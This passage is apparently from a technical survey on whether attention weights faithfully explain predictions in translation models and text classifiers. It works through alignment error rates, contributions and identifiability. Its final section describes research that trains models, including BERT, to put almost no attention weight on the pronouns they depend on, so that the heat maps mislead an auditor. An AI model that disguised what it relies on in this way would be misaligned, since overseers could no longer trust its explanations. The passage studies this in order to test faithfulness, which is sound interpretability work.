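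*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) used gradient times input instead, partly because gradients, unlike attention weights, can differ between candidate words. On German to English, raw gradients from a Transformer had an alignment error rate (AER) of 77.7%, much worse than attention's 53.4%. Averaging the gradients over 30 slightly noisy copies of the input lowered their AER to 36.4%. For a convolutional model, the smoothed gradients scored 27.3% and attention 38.5%. Applying the same noise to the attention weights mostly made them worse.

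In one of their examples, a German sentence contains "nur" ("only"), and the signed gradient score of "nur" for the output word "should" was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" made "should" less likely. Nobody would align the two words, so an alignment method should discard the negative score, but an explanation of the output should keep it. Attention weights can't represent this kind of influence because they can't be negative.

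### Choosing a layer, or training one

The comparison by Ding and colleagues somewhat understates how well attention can align words, because they averaged the heads of the Transformer's top layer. Garg and colleagues measured every layer of a six-layer Transformer on the same German-to-English test sentences. From bottom to top, the AERs were 90.0%, 91.0%, 94.5%, 41.2%, 32.6% and 56.3%. The fifth layer did better than the smoothed gradients, though in a different model. It was also the best layer for Romanian to English and English to French.

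| German to English, AER | Attention weights | Alternative | Statistical aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghader and Monz, recurrent | 37% | none | 31% |
| Li and colleagues, Transformer | 54.0% (best layer) | 42.8% (removal) | 26.6% |
| Ding and colleagues, Transformer | 53.4% (top layer) | 36.4% (smoothed gradients) | 28.4% |
| Garg and colleagues, Transformer | 32.6% (best layer) | 16.0% (trained head) | 18.9% |

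Training data and model settings differ between the rows, so small differences mean little, but the AERs in the attention column vary widely. Finding the best layer requires human alignments, and the best layer may differ in another model. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the weights close to an alignment. In a larger English-to-German system that Garg and colleagues trained, the weights came closest to the human alignments in the fifth pass through the training data, with an AER of 42.7%. The AER had risen to 66.5% in the finished model.

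Garg and colleagues therefore added an incentive. They picked one head in the fifth layer, more or less arbitrarily, and trained the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda \mathcal{L}_a$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the usual translation loss, $\mathcal{L}_a$ grows as the head's weights depart from a given alignment, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. With alignments from GIZA++ as the target, the head reached an AER of 16.0% and so surpassed its teacher, which scored 18.9%. In a larger German-to-English system, the BLEU score was 33.1 with and without the extra training.

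That result is excellent for alignment but almost worthless as evidence about importance, for two reasons. First, Garg and colleagues trained only one head to align so that the model could rely on the others, and we would expect an unchanged BLEU score whether or not it did. Second, the head learns to align in a separate pass through the decoder, during which the entire translation is visible. The weights from that pass are not the ones the model used to choose its words, and they would arguably count as post-hoc under the definition of Danilevsky and colleagues.

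### What a match is worth

Suppose a model is translating "The children slept" into German and has written "Die Kinder". The next word should be "schliefen", which any annotator would align with "slept". For a single child, though, the German would be "schlief", while the English would still be "slept", so the word "slept" alone doesn't tell the decoder to use the plural. The decoder could get the plural from the hidden state of "children", from the hidden state of "slept" if context mixing has put it there, or from "Kinder" in the prefix.

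If a row put about half its weight on "children", and that was its largest weight, it would count as an error even if the model did get the plural there. A row with 0.95 on "slept" would be a perfect match however the model got the plural. AER gives the second row the better score in every case, because it measures agreement with people who were asked about translation and knew nothing about the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it tests plausibility. So neither mismatches nor the trained head's good scores prove whether the weights are faithful.

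The same objection applies to the post-hoc methods. Producing better alignments does not make gradients better explanations. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for such methods because alignment is ambiguous, and they suggest tasks with a clearer right answer, such as subject-verb agreement. Li and colleagues, however, defend alignment as a diagnostic tool. In their tests, words with the wrong alignment, as judged by removal, were more likely to be mistranslated.

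Attention weights can also help diagnose translation errors. Tang and colleagues found that ambiguous nouns were translated correctly more often when they had more weight, and that many nouns with a weight below 0.3 were missing from the translation. A low weight can therefore be a sign of an omission, though it doesn't show the cause.

### Timestamps and live translation

In current speech systems, engineers use cross-attention to align output words with moments in a recording. One of the uses that Papi and colleagues listed in 2025 is producing timestamps, which only requires finding the right location, whether or not the sound there was important for the prediction. Anyone can check that location against the recording. An error of one position usually shifts the timestamp by a fraction of a second, whereas in text it points to the wrong word.

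Simultaneous translation requires more of the weights. The 2026 pocket-sized system built on Canary treats a token as safe to release if its attention falls on older audio, which assumes that attention shows what the token depends on. Context mixing can undermine this assumption, since the hidden state at an earlier position may already contain information from later audio. The risk matters less to developers than to someone who wants an explanation, because developers can measure delay and translation quality directly and adjust the threshold until both are acceptable.

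## How much does a weighted feature contribute to the output?

The exact size of an attention weight matters for explaining an output, unlike for assigning a timestamp. A weight of 0.6 sets one vector's share of a sum of vectors, but a vector can have a large share of that sum and still add almost nothing to the score of the word the model picks.

### Weight times read-out

The simplest model that shows this has one attention head followed by a linear read-out. Let $v_j$ be the value vector at source position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight. The head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. To score the candidate "cat", the model takes the dot product of that sum with a learned vector $u$ that belongs to the word "cat":

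$$s = u \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(u \cdot v_j)$$

The right-hand side splits the score exactly into one term per position, called that position's contribution. Each contribution is the position's weight times its read-out $r_j = u \cdot v_j$, which measures how strongly the value vector favours "cat".

In the toy translation of "Katze schläft", the weights were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The read-outs below are invented.

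| Source position | Weight | Read-out for "cat" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katze | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| schläft | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| end mark | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The score for "cat" is 0.56. The end mark has 60% of the attention weight but supplies only about a tenth of the score. "Katze" has half as much weight and contributes more than 0.56. "schläft" lowers the score, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative.

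Each candidate word has its own vector $u$ and therefore its own read-outs, but the weights are the same for all candidates. Suppose the value vector of "Katze" encoded little more than "some animal" and had a read-out of 1.9 for "dog". The position would then contribute 0.57 to the score of "dog" and 0.60 to that of "cat", a lead of only 0.03 for "cat". Anyone reporting a contribution therefore has to specify whether it is to a word's score or to its lead over another candidate.

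### Taking a position away

If we set the end mark's value vector to zero and leave the weights alone, the score falls by 0.06, which is the end mark's contribution. If we delete the position instead, the softmax redistributes its weight among the others. "Katze" then gets 0.75 and "schläft" 0.25, and the score rises to 1.25. Deleting only "Katze" gives the other two positions weights of about 0.14 and 0.86, and the score drops to about −0.06.

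Both results follow from one formula. Because the weights sum to one, the score is a weighted average of the read-outs, and deleting position $j$ lowers it by

$$s - s_{-j} = \frac{\alpha_j\,(r_j - s)}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

The sign depends on whether the read-out is above or below the total. The end mark's read-out of 0.1 is positive, but it pulls the average down because it is below the total of 0.56.

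The same difference appears in the derivative. If we nudge the attention score $e_j$, the number that goes into the softmax, the output score changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j\,(r_j - s)$$

| Source position | Contribution | Fall in score when deleted | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katze | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.432 |
| schläft | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.156 |
| end mark | 0.06 | −0.69 | −0.276 |

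(The derivatives add up to zero, because raising all the attention scores by the same amount changes nothing.)

Of the three, the end mark has the largest effect when deleted, and the effect is in the opposite direction from the one its contribution suggests. Zeroing a vector and deleting a position define a feature's absence differently, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which definition they use, among other choices.

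Contributions also depend on where the zero point of the read-outs is set. Adding 1 to every read-out would make the score 1.56 and the contributions 0.90, 0.00 and 0.66. The end mark would then look important, although the derivatives and the effects of deletion would not change.

### Long vectors and short ones

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined how far the second factor matters in trained models. They write the output of a head as

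$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f$ multiplies the hidden state $x_j$ by the value matrix and by the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. In place of the weight, they measure the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

Kobayashi and colleagues first tried this on BERT, an encoder-only language model trained to fill in missing words. The length of $f(x)$ typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average, so for most words the weight was a reasonable guide to the length of what the head added. The exceptions were the separator marks between passages, the mark at the start, commas and periods. These had very large weights, but their vectors tended to be short when their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. They use this to explain an odd earlier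 result, that changing the large weights on separators made no difference to the words BERT predicted.

BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector (rarer words tended to have longer vectors) but only 0.06 with its weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a six-layer German-to-English Transformer five times and extracted word alignments from its cross-attention. They compared each row of weights with both the word the decoder had just taken in and the word it was about to write. For example, when the decoder had just taken in "a" and was about to write "student", the early layers tended to put their weight on the German for "a" and the later layers on the German for "student".

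| Alignment error rate, lower is better | Weights | Weighted lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Word about to be written, best layer | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| Word about to be written, mean of all layers | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Word just written, best layer | 29.8% | 25.0% |
| Word just written, mean of all layers | 68.5% | 60.4% |

Including the vector lengths improved alignment in every row, and much of the gain came from end marks with heavy weights and short vectors. Good alignment does not prove faithfulness, but this correction came from the model's own arithmetic rather than a human alignment, so it is more interesting than the same gain from a specially trained head.

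I would be more cautious about which word a strong layer explains. The layer that added the longest vectors had an error rate of 25.0% for the word the model had just written and 83.0% for the next word. Much of what cross-attention adds, measured by length, therefore seems to come from the source word for a token the model has already written. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for future work.

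Length is also only a proxy for contribution. A long value vector at right angles to $u$ has a read-out of zero, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out. Length has no sign and doesn't depend on the candidate word. It measures how much a position changes the decoder's vector, which is closer to the output than the weight is, but it doesn't measure how much the position contributes to "cat".

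### The way around the source

In a Transformer, the decoder adds the output of cross-attention to its existing vector. This residual path lets information from the target prefix bypass cross-attention. If the decoder's existing vector added 5.0 to the score of "cat" in the toy example, the total would be 5.56 and the source would account for only about a tenth of it, but the attention weights would still be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

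A model may control this balance through the end mark. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained the same kind of German-to-English model and found that the end mark's value vectors had almost no length in any head. In one of five training runs, the final full stop played this role instead. Weight on such a position adds almost nothing to the sum and leaves less weight for the real words, so what the decoder carries forward comes mostly from the prefix.

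The influence of the source words and of the prefix was compared by adding a little noise to each set of vectors separately and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. In a sentence that begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", the prefix had a large influence on "gentlemen", and the cross-attention put much of its weight on the closing tokens. Across the whole test set, 49.1% of adpositions (mostly prepositions such as "of" and "for") had more than half their weight on the end mark or final full stop, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers.

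Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the model uses these tokens to regulate how much the source and the prefix each contribute, and that cross-attention is therefore well suited to explaining translations. The short vectors are solid evidence that the weight on these tokens adds little to the output. The evidence for the link to the prefix is suggestive but weaker, since it consists of one sentence worked through in detail and word classes that fit the pattern.

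If they are right, a heavy weight on the end mark indicates that the source as a whole contributes little at this step, which is not what Bahdanau's reading implies. In the toy example, too, the end mark contributes only 0.06, yet moving more weight to it lowers the score of "cat".

Setting the weights of the closing tokens to zero and taking the largest remaining weight reduced the best layer's error rate for the word about to be written from 47.7% to 39.3%, slightly lower than the rate with vector lengths. So the right source word often already had a sizeable weight, but a closing token had a larger one.

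### Different weights, same sum

If two positions have the same value vector, any split of their combined weight between them gives the same output. Different weights can also give the same output when one value vector is a weighted average of others.

Suppose the value vectors in the toy example were single numbers, equal to the read-outs 2.0, −1.0 and 0.1. Then the weights 0.41, 0.29 and 0.30 also give a sum of 0.56, as do 0.52, 0.48 and 0, which put no weight on the end mark. The rest of the network would compute the same output in each case, because it receives only the sum.

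Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this must happen once a sequence is long enough. They define attention weights as identifiable if the output of the head determines them uniquely. Stack the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ into a matrix $T$ with one row per position. A change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the output as it was if

$$\tilde a\, T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0$$

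The second condition keeps the total at one. If the value vectors have $d_v$ numbers, the conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations, so with more than $d_v + 1$ positions there is always a nonzero change that satisfies them. The new weights must also not be negative. Because a softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, any small enough multiple of this change is allowed, and there are infinitely many such multiples.

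In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so the theorem applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. Most single sentences are shorter than that, but Brunner and colleagues mention document translation with 1,000 tokens as a case where it does apply. Below 66 tokens, weights can still be interchangeable, but only if the value vectors happen to be dependent on one another.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* raises a fair objection to the proof. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points to the step that Brunner and colleagues left out, the computation of the weights from queries and keys. A row of numbers that would give the same output is not necessarily a row that the model could produce, and how free the model is depends strongly on the size of the key vectors. (Other researchers have searched trained models for alternative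 weights directly.)

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and interpreting only the rest, which they call effective attention. When they did this, the peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappeared. However, effective attention may contain negative numbers and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention treats weight as either cancelled or not, and so ignores the lengths of the remaining vectors. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective attention is also identical to the ordinary weights.

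The model did compute one particular row, and it added up the contributions from that row. The theorem is consistent with this, but it undermines treating a weight as the reason for an output. If the score would have been 0.56 whether the weight on the end mark was 0.6 or 0, then the 0.6 cannot by itself be the reason for the score.

### What is in a hidden state

So far we have assigned each contribution to a position. To assign it to a word, we need to know what the hidden state at that position contains, and context mixing makes this difficult.

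In a Transformer encoder, each layer replaces the vector at position $j$ with something close to

$$h_j' = h_j + \sum_k \beta_{jk}\, v_k$$

where the $\beta_{jk}$ are self-attention weights and the $v_k$ are value vectors from all positions. (Several heads and some further processing come on top of this.) After one layer, the vector for "Katze" contains a little of "schläft" and of the end mark. The next layer blends vectors that are already blends. Recurrent encoders mix context too.

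Suppose that only the end mark's state is mixed, and that its read-out of 0.1 is the sum of 1.5 from "Katze", −0.9 from "schläft" and −0.5 from the mark itself. Its contribution of 0.06 then splits into 0.90, −0.54 and −0.30. Adding these to what the other two positions contribute gives new totals for the words:

| | Contribution of the position | Contribution of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Katze | 0.60 | 1.50 |
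| schläft | −0.10 | −0.64 |
| end mark | 0.06 | −0.30 |

The score is still 0.56. The position that looked negligible carried more of "Katze" than the position of "Katze" did.

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT on 408 short texts. For every hidden vector, they computed the gradient with respect to each input token and divided its length by the total over all tokens. The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first of twelve layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of the hidden vectors were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

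The input words can still usually be recovered from the hidden vectors, however. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn hidden vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the nearest token in the same text. Even in the last layer, they recovered the right token 93% of the time. A vector can depend mostly on the surrounding words and still contain enough information about its own word to distinguish it from the others in the text. Brunner and colleagues also found that most of the context came from nearby words, so a heat map that is off by one or two positions may be a more typical result of mixing than one that is completely wrong.

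These shares measure sensitivity in a model that does not translate, so they shouldn't be read as exact proportions of content in a translation encoder. Papi and colleagues have since estimated the effect of mixing in speech models. The general problem persists in newer models. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe attention weights as increasingly diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction to particular input tokens.

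### More heads and later layers

With several heads, the contribution of a position is still a sum:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \sum_h \alpha_j^{h}\, r_j^{h}$$

Each head $h$ has its own weights and read-outs. Averaging the weights across heads first loses the information about which weight goes with which read-out. Suppose there are two heads, and "Katze" has a weight of 0.9 and a read-out of 0.1 in one, and a weight of 0.1 and a read-out of 4.0 in the other. Its true contribution is 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.49. Multiplying the average weight, 0.5, by the average read-out, 2.05, and doubling the result for two heads gives 2.05 instead.

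Kobayashi and colleagues avoided this by adding up the weighted vectors across heads before measuring the length of the sum. Ferrando and Costa-jussà kept the weights but gave more influence to heads with larger gradients. In the best layer, this lowered the alignment error rate by 2.7 points for the word just written, but by only 0.1 points for the word about to be written.

Non-linear layers are a more serious obstacle because the score after them no longer splits automatically into a sum. Suppose the toy score of 0.56 first passes through a unit that subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. The unit outputs 0. Deleting "Katze" or "schläft" leaves the output at 0, and only deleting the end mark raises it, to 0.25. The contributions of 0.60, −0.10 and 0.06 are still correct for the unit's input, but not for its output. Dividing the output among the inputs requires an additional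 rule, and different rules give different answers.

A real decoder has such layers after every cross-attention layer, and its normalisation steps rescale each vector according to the spread of its values. Each position's contribution therefore depends on what all the others have added.

### Three explanations of one small model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for the explanations that gradients and LIME produce for a model simple enough for exact comparison. The model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using a single attention layer with several heads and a linear read-out. The query comes from a special classification token, and a positive score means a positive review.

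For one head, with $e_j$ for the input vector of word $j$, $q$ for the query and $d$ for its length, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_j} s = \alpha_j W_v^\top u + \frac{\alpha_j}{\sqrt{d}}\,(r_j - s)\, W_k^\top q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. A small change to a word's vector has two effects. It changes the word's value vector, which gives the first term, and it changes the attention weights, which gives the second. The second term contains the factor $\alpha_j(r_j - s)$ from the toy derivative.

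Both terms are proportional to the weight. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the correlation between gradients and attention weights in simple models, but warn that it may not hold in deeper ones. But both terms also contain the read-out vector $u$, so a word with a large weight can still have a negative gradient score.

By this formula, gradient times input equals the contribution plus the attention score times the toy derivative. The attention scores that produced the row 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 were 1.10, 0 and 1.79, so gradient times input is 1.08 for "Katze", −0.10 for "schläft" and −0.43 for the end mark.

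LIME, which here swaps the removed words for a placeholder, comes out closer to the plain contribution. For long documents without repeated words, its coefficient for a word is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(\alpha_j r_j - \tilde\alpha_j \tilde r_j\big)$$

Here $\tilde\alpha_j$ and $\tilde r_j$ are the weight and read-out that the placeholder would have in the same position. LIME therefore compares a word's contribution with that of its replacement, and a badly chosen placeholder will distort every coefficient. In experiments on real reviews, the formula matched LIME's output well even when words were repeated.

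The two post-hoc methods can give the same word scores of opposite sign. If the placeholder's read-out is zero, LIME gives a positive coefficient to a word with a small positive read-out. Gradient times input can give that word a negative score, as it does for the end mark, because it also includes the word's effect on the other words' weights.

Lopardo and colleagues show one review in which every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Only the attention weights, whether taken as the average or the maximum over heads, ranked "popular" highest. They conclude from this example and the formulas that post-hoc methods provide more useful insights than attention weights.

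The formulas show that attention weights leave out the read-out, which the other two methods include, but not that an explanation has to be post-hoc. In this model, each value vector depends only on one word and its position, so there is no context mixing. The model also has no residual path or later non-linear layer. One could multiply each weight by its read-out, average over the heads, and get exact contributions from numbers the model has already computed. A translation model has all the complications that Lopardo and colleagues left out, and they expect that errors in such approximations could build up from layer to layer in deeper networks.

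## Can different weights give the same prediction?

Brunner and colleagues proved that for a long enough text, infinitely many rows of attention weights give the same output. These alternatives may be almost identical to the original row, so the proof doesn't show how far a trained model's weights can move before the prediction changes. Several teams measured this in 2019, mostly on text classifiers, and drew opposite conclusions even though their results hardly conflict.

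A text classifier is simpler than a translation model because it makes one prediction and has no target prefix. It encodes a text into hidden states, computes a weight for each one and predicts from their weighted sum.

### "Waste" and "was"

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions. Their main model had a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions (a BiLSTM) and a linear read-out from the attention-weighted sum. For comparison, they trained a version that encodes each word separately, without context. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows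 from another.

To check the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (with the weights held fixed), and by removal, which they call leave-one-out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that, ties aside, 70% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

| Average τ with attention weights | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, word-by-word encoder |
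|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

(The ranges cover the predicted classes.) Agreement was much better without context mixing, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the mixing weakens it in the recurrent models. Researchers also dispute how much such measures should be expected to agree.

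To test the second expectation, they took a trained model and changed only its weights. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights among its positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was tiny even though one position had a very large weight. For example, the weights highlighted "waste" in a negative film review, and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

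In the other experiment, an optimiser searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. For a single alternative row $\tilde\alpha$ and a two-way classifier with output $\hat y$, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical rows and about 0.69 for rows that don't overlap at all. The search got close to the maximum for many texts. For the film review, it found a row that highlighted "was" and still gave a prediction of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to present either heat map as the reason for it.

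The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that strongly indicate the disease. When the model predicted no diabetes, alternative weights were easy to find.

The tolerance of 0.01 also allows larger changes in the classifier's score when the model is confident. The classifier squashes this score into a probability, which is its output. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and any score below −3.9 would stay within the tolerance. Near an output of 0.5, the score could move by only 0.04. For a clearly negative review, the alternative weights may therefore have changed the score considerably without visibly changing the prediction.

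### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, ignoring what the encoder had done to the words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, choosing among five or ten classes. Some classifiers attended to all the words at once. Others attended to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these they tested the sentence weights. To remove a position, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to one.

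Removing the position with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. This gives some support to interpreting the weights as importance. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the effects of removing them often differed by close to zero. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of texts, although these models typically had ten sentences or fewer to attend to.

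Serrano and Smith then removed positions in descending order of attention weight until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the prediction after few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but for ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. For some models that attended to hundreds of words, the predicted class did not change until a large share of the positions had been removed.

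The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better.

Shuffling the weights and removing positions probably detect the same thing. If a recurrent encoder has spread the same evidence across the whole text, the read-outs at all positions are similar, so redistributing the weights or removing one position hardly changes the prediction.

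Despite these results, the word "waste" may have been important. The encoder could have spread its influence to every hidden state, in which case the heat map picked the right word even though the prediction didn't depend on the weight at its position. Testing this requires deleting the word from the text. The modest correlations with leave-one-out scores are therefore better evidence about words than the swapped weights, which received most of the discussion.

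### Four tests of whether the weights mean anything

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights on two grounds. The first is that a model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce the alternative weights.

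The second objection is that attention weights offer an explanation, which need not be the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights lead to the same result.

In one question-answering example, the passage reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model put its weight on Sandra's "garden", and the search moved the weight to John's, which changed the output by only 0.003. The two positions presumably have similar value vectors, so moving weight between them barely affects the output. The original weights point to the right evidence, and finding an alternative that points to the wrong evidence doesn't make them any worse. But we can't tell from the unchanged answer which "garden"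 the model relied on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests, using six of the classification tasks and the same kind of recurrent model.

**Uniform weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models in which every position always had the same weight. On the two news tasks, F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01 (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). The largest drop was on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excluded the news tasks from their later experiments. Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on one of those tasks, 20 Newsgroups, so part of the evidence against attention came from a task where learned weights barely improved the predictions. A user looking at a heat map from such a model could not tell that the weights made so little difference.

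Eight models that differed only in their random starting values were trained to measure how much weights ordinarily vary. The weights were surprisingly stable on the film review sentences. They varied a lot for texts without diabetes, which makes the alternatives found by the search look less remarkable. But this variation can also count against treating weights as explanations, because ordinary models trained on the same data for the same task can assign quite different weights to the same text.

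One test replaced the recurrent encoder with a simpler network that processes each word on its own, and forced that network to use frozen weights from elsewhere. If the recurrent model's weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network.

| F1 of the word-by-word model | Uniform weights | Its own learned weights | Recurrent model's weights | Adversarial model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
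| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The borrowed weights beat the weights that the simpler model learned on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words are useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the weights as a measure of token importance that does not depend on the model. This property is different from faithfulness. A list of words that doctors associate with diabetes might also help the simpler model without explaining anything about the recurrent one.

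**Adversarial training.** The last column comes from the test that answers their own first objection. They trained a complete second model to imitate the predictions of an ordinary one while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the ordinary model. TVD measures how much their predictions differ, KL measures how much their weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Since the same parameters had to work for every text, the adversary was much more constrained than Jain and Wallace's search.

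It still succeeded, though how well depended on the task. On full film reviews, one adversary's weights diverged from the ordinary weights by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 was 0.905, slightly above the ordinary model's 0.902. On diabetes, the adversary matched the ordinary model's F1 of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409, but its F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial weights exist, but that the per-text search made them seem considerably easier to find than they are.

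They also point out that the adversary's weights mostly failed as guides for the simpler, word-by-word model, and take this as evidence that ordinary training learns something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily fake. Context mixing suggests a less favourable reading. A recurrent adversary can put its weight on "was" and still predict well, because the hidden state at "was" may contain the evidence from "waste". The simpler model receives only the word "was" and fails. So weights can be useless as a guide to words and still accurately show which hidden states their own model used.

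### Training a model to hide what it uses

A test of faithfulness needs a case in which the experimenter knows what the model depends on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, constructed several. They dismissed swapped weights as rows that no model would ever have produced and nobody would have relied on. Their own approach was to train models whose actual weights would mislead an auditor. They chose a set $I$ of words that the task requires and added a penalty to the training loss:

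$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when these words have no weight and grows without limit as they take up all of it.

In one dataset, the pronouns in a biography determine whether it is labeled female or male. A model that gets nearly all the labels right must be using the pronouns, and models trained without pronouns did far worse.

| Model | Accuracy without pronouns | Ordinary training: accuracy and weight on pronouns | With the penalty: accuracy and weight on pronouns |
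|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over single words | 66.8% | 100%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 0.8% |
| Recurrent encoder | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
| BERT, largest weight in any head | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.8%, under 0.0001% |

The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised weight on the review. The recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and the simplest model's fell to chance. BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%.

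When the pronouns' weights were set to exactly zero after training, the recurrent model still got over 99% of the labels right, so the neighbouring hidden states must have contained the information. The simplest model, which cannot pass information between words, fell to about 50%. It had been relying on the pronouns' own vectors, which had grown much longer during training and so offset their small weights.

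These two models break different links in the reasoning from weights to important words. In the recurrent model, the tiny weight was right about the hidden state at the pronoun, which the model could do without, but wrong about the pronoun. In the simplest model, the weight was wrong even about the vector it multiplied. (BERT's case is less clear. Pruthi and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between the penalised words and the others, and they documented the longer vectors only in the simplest model.)

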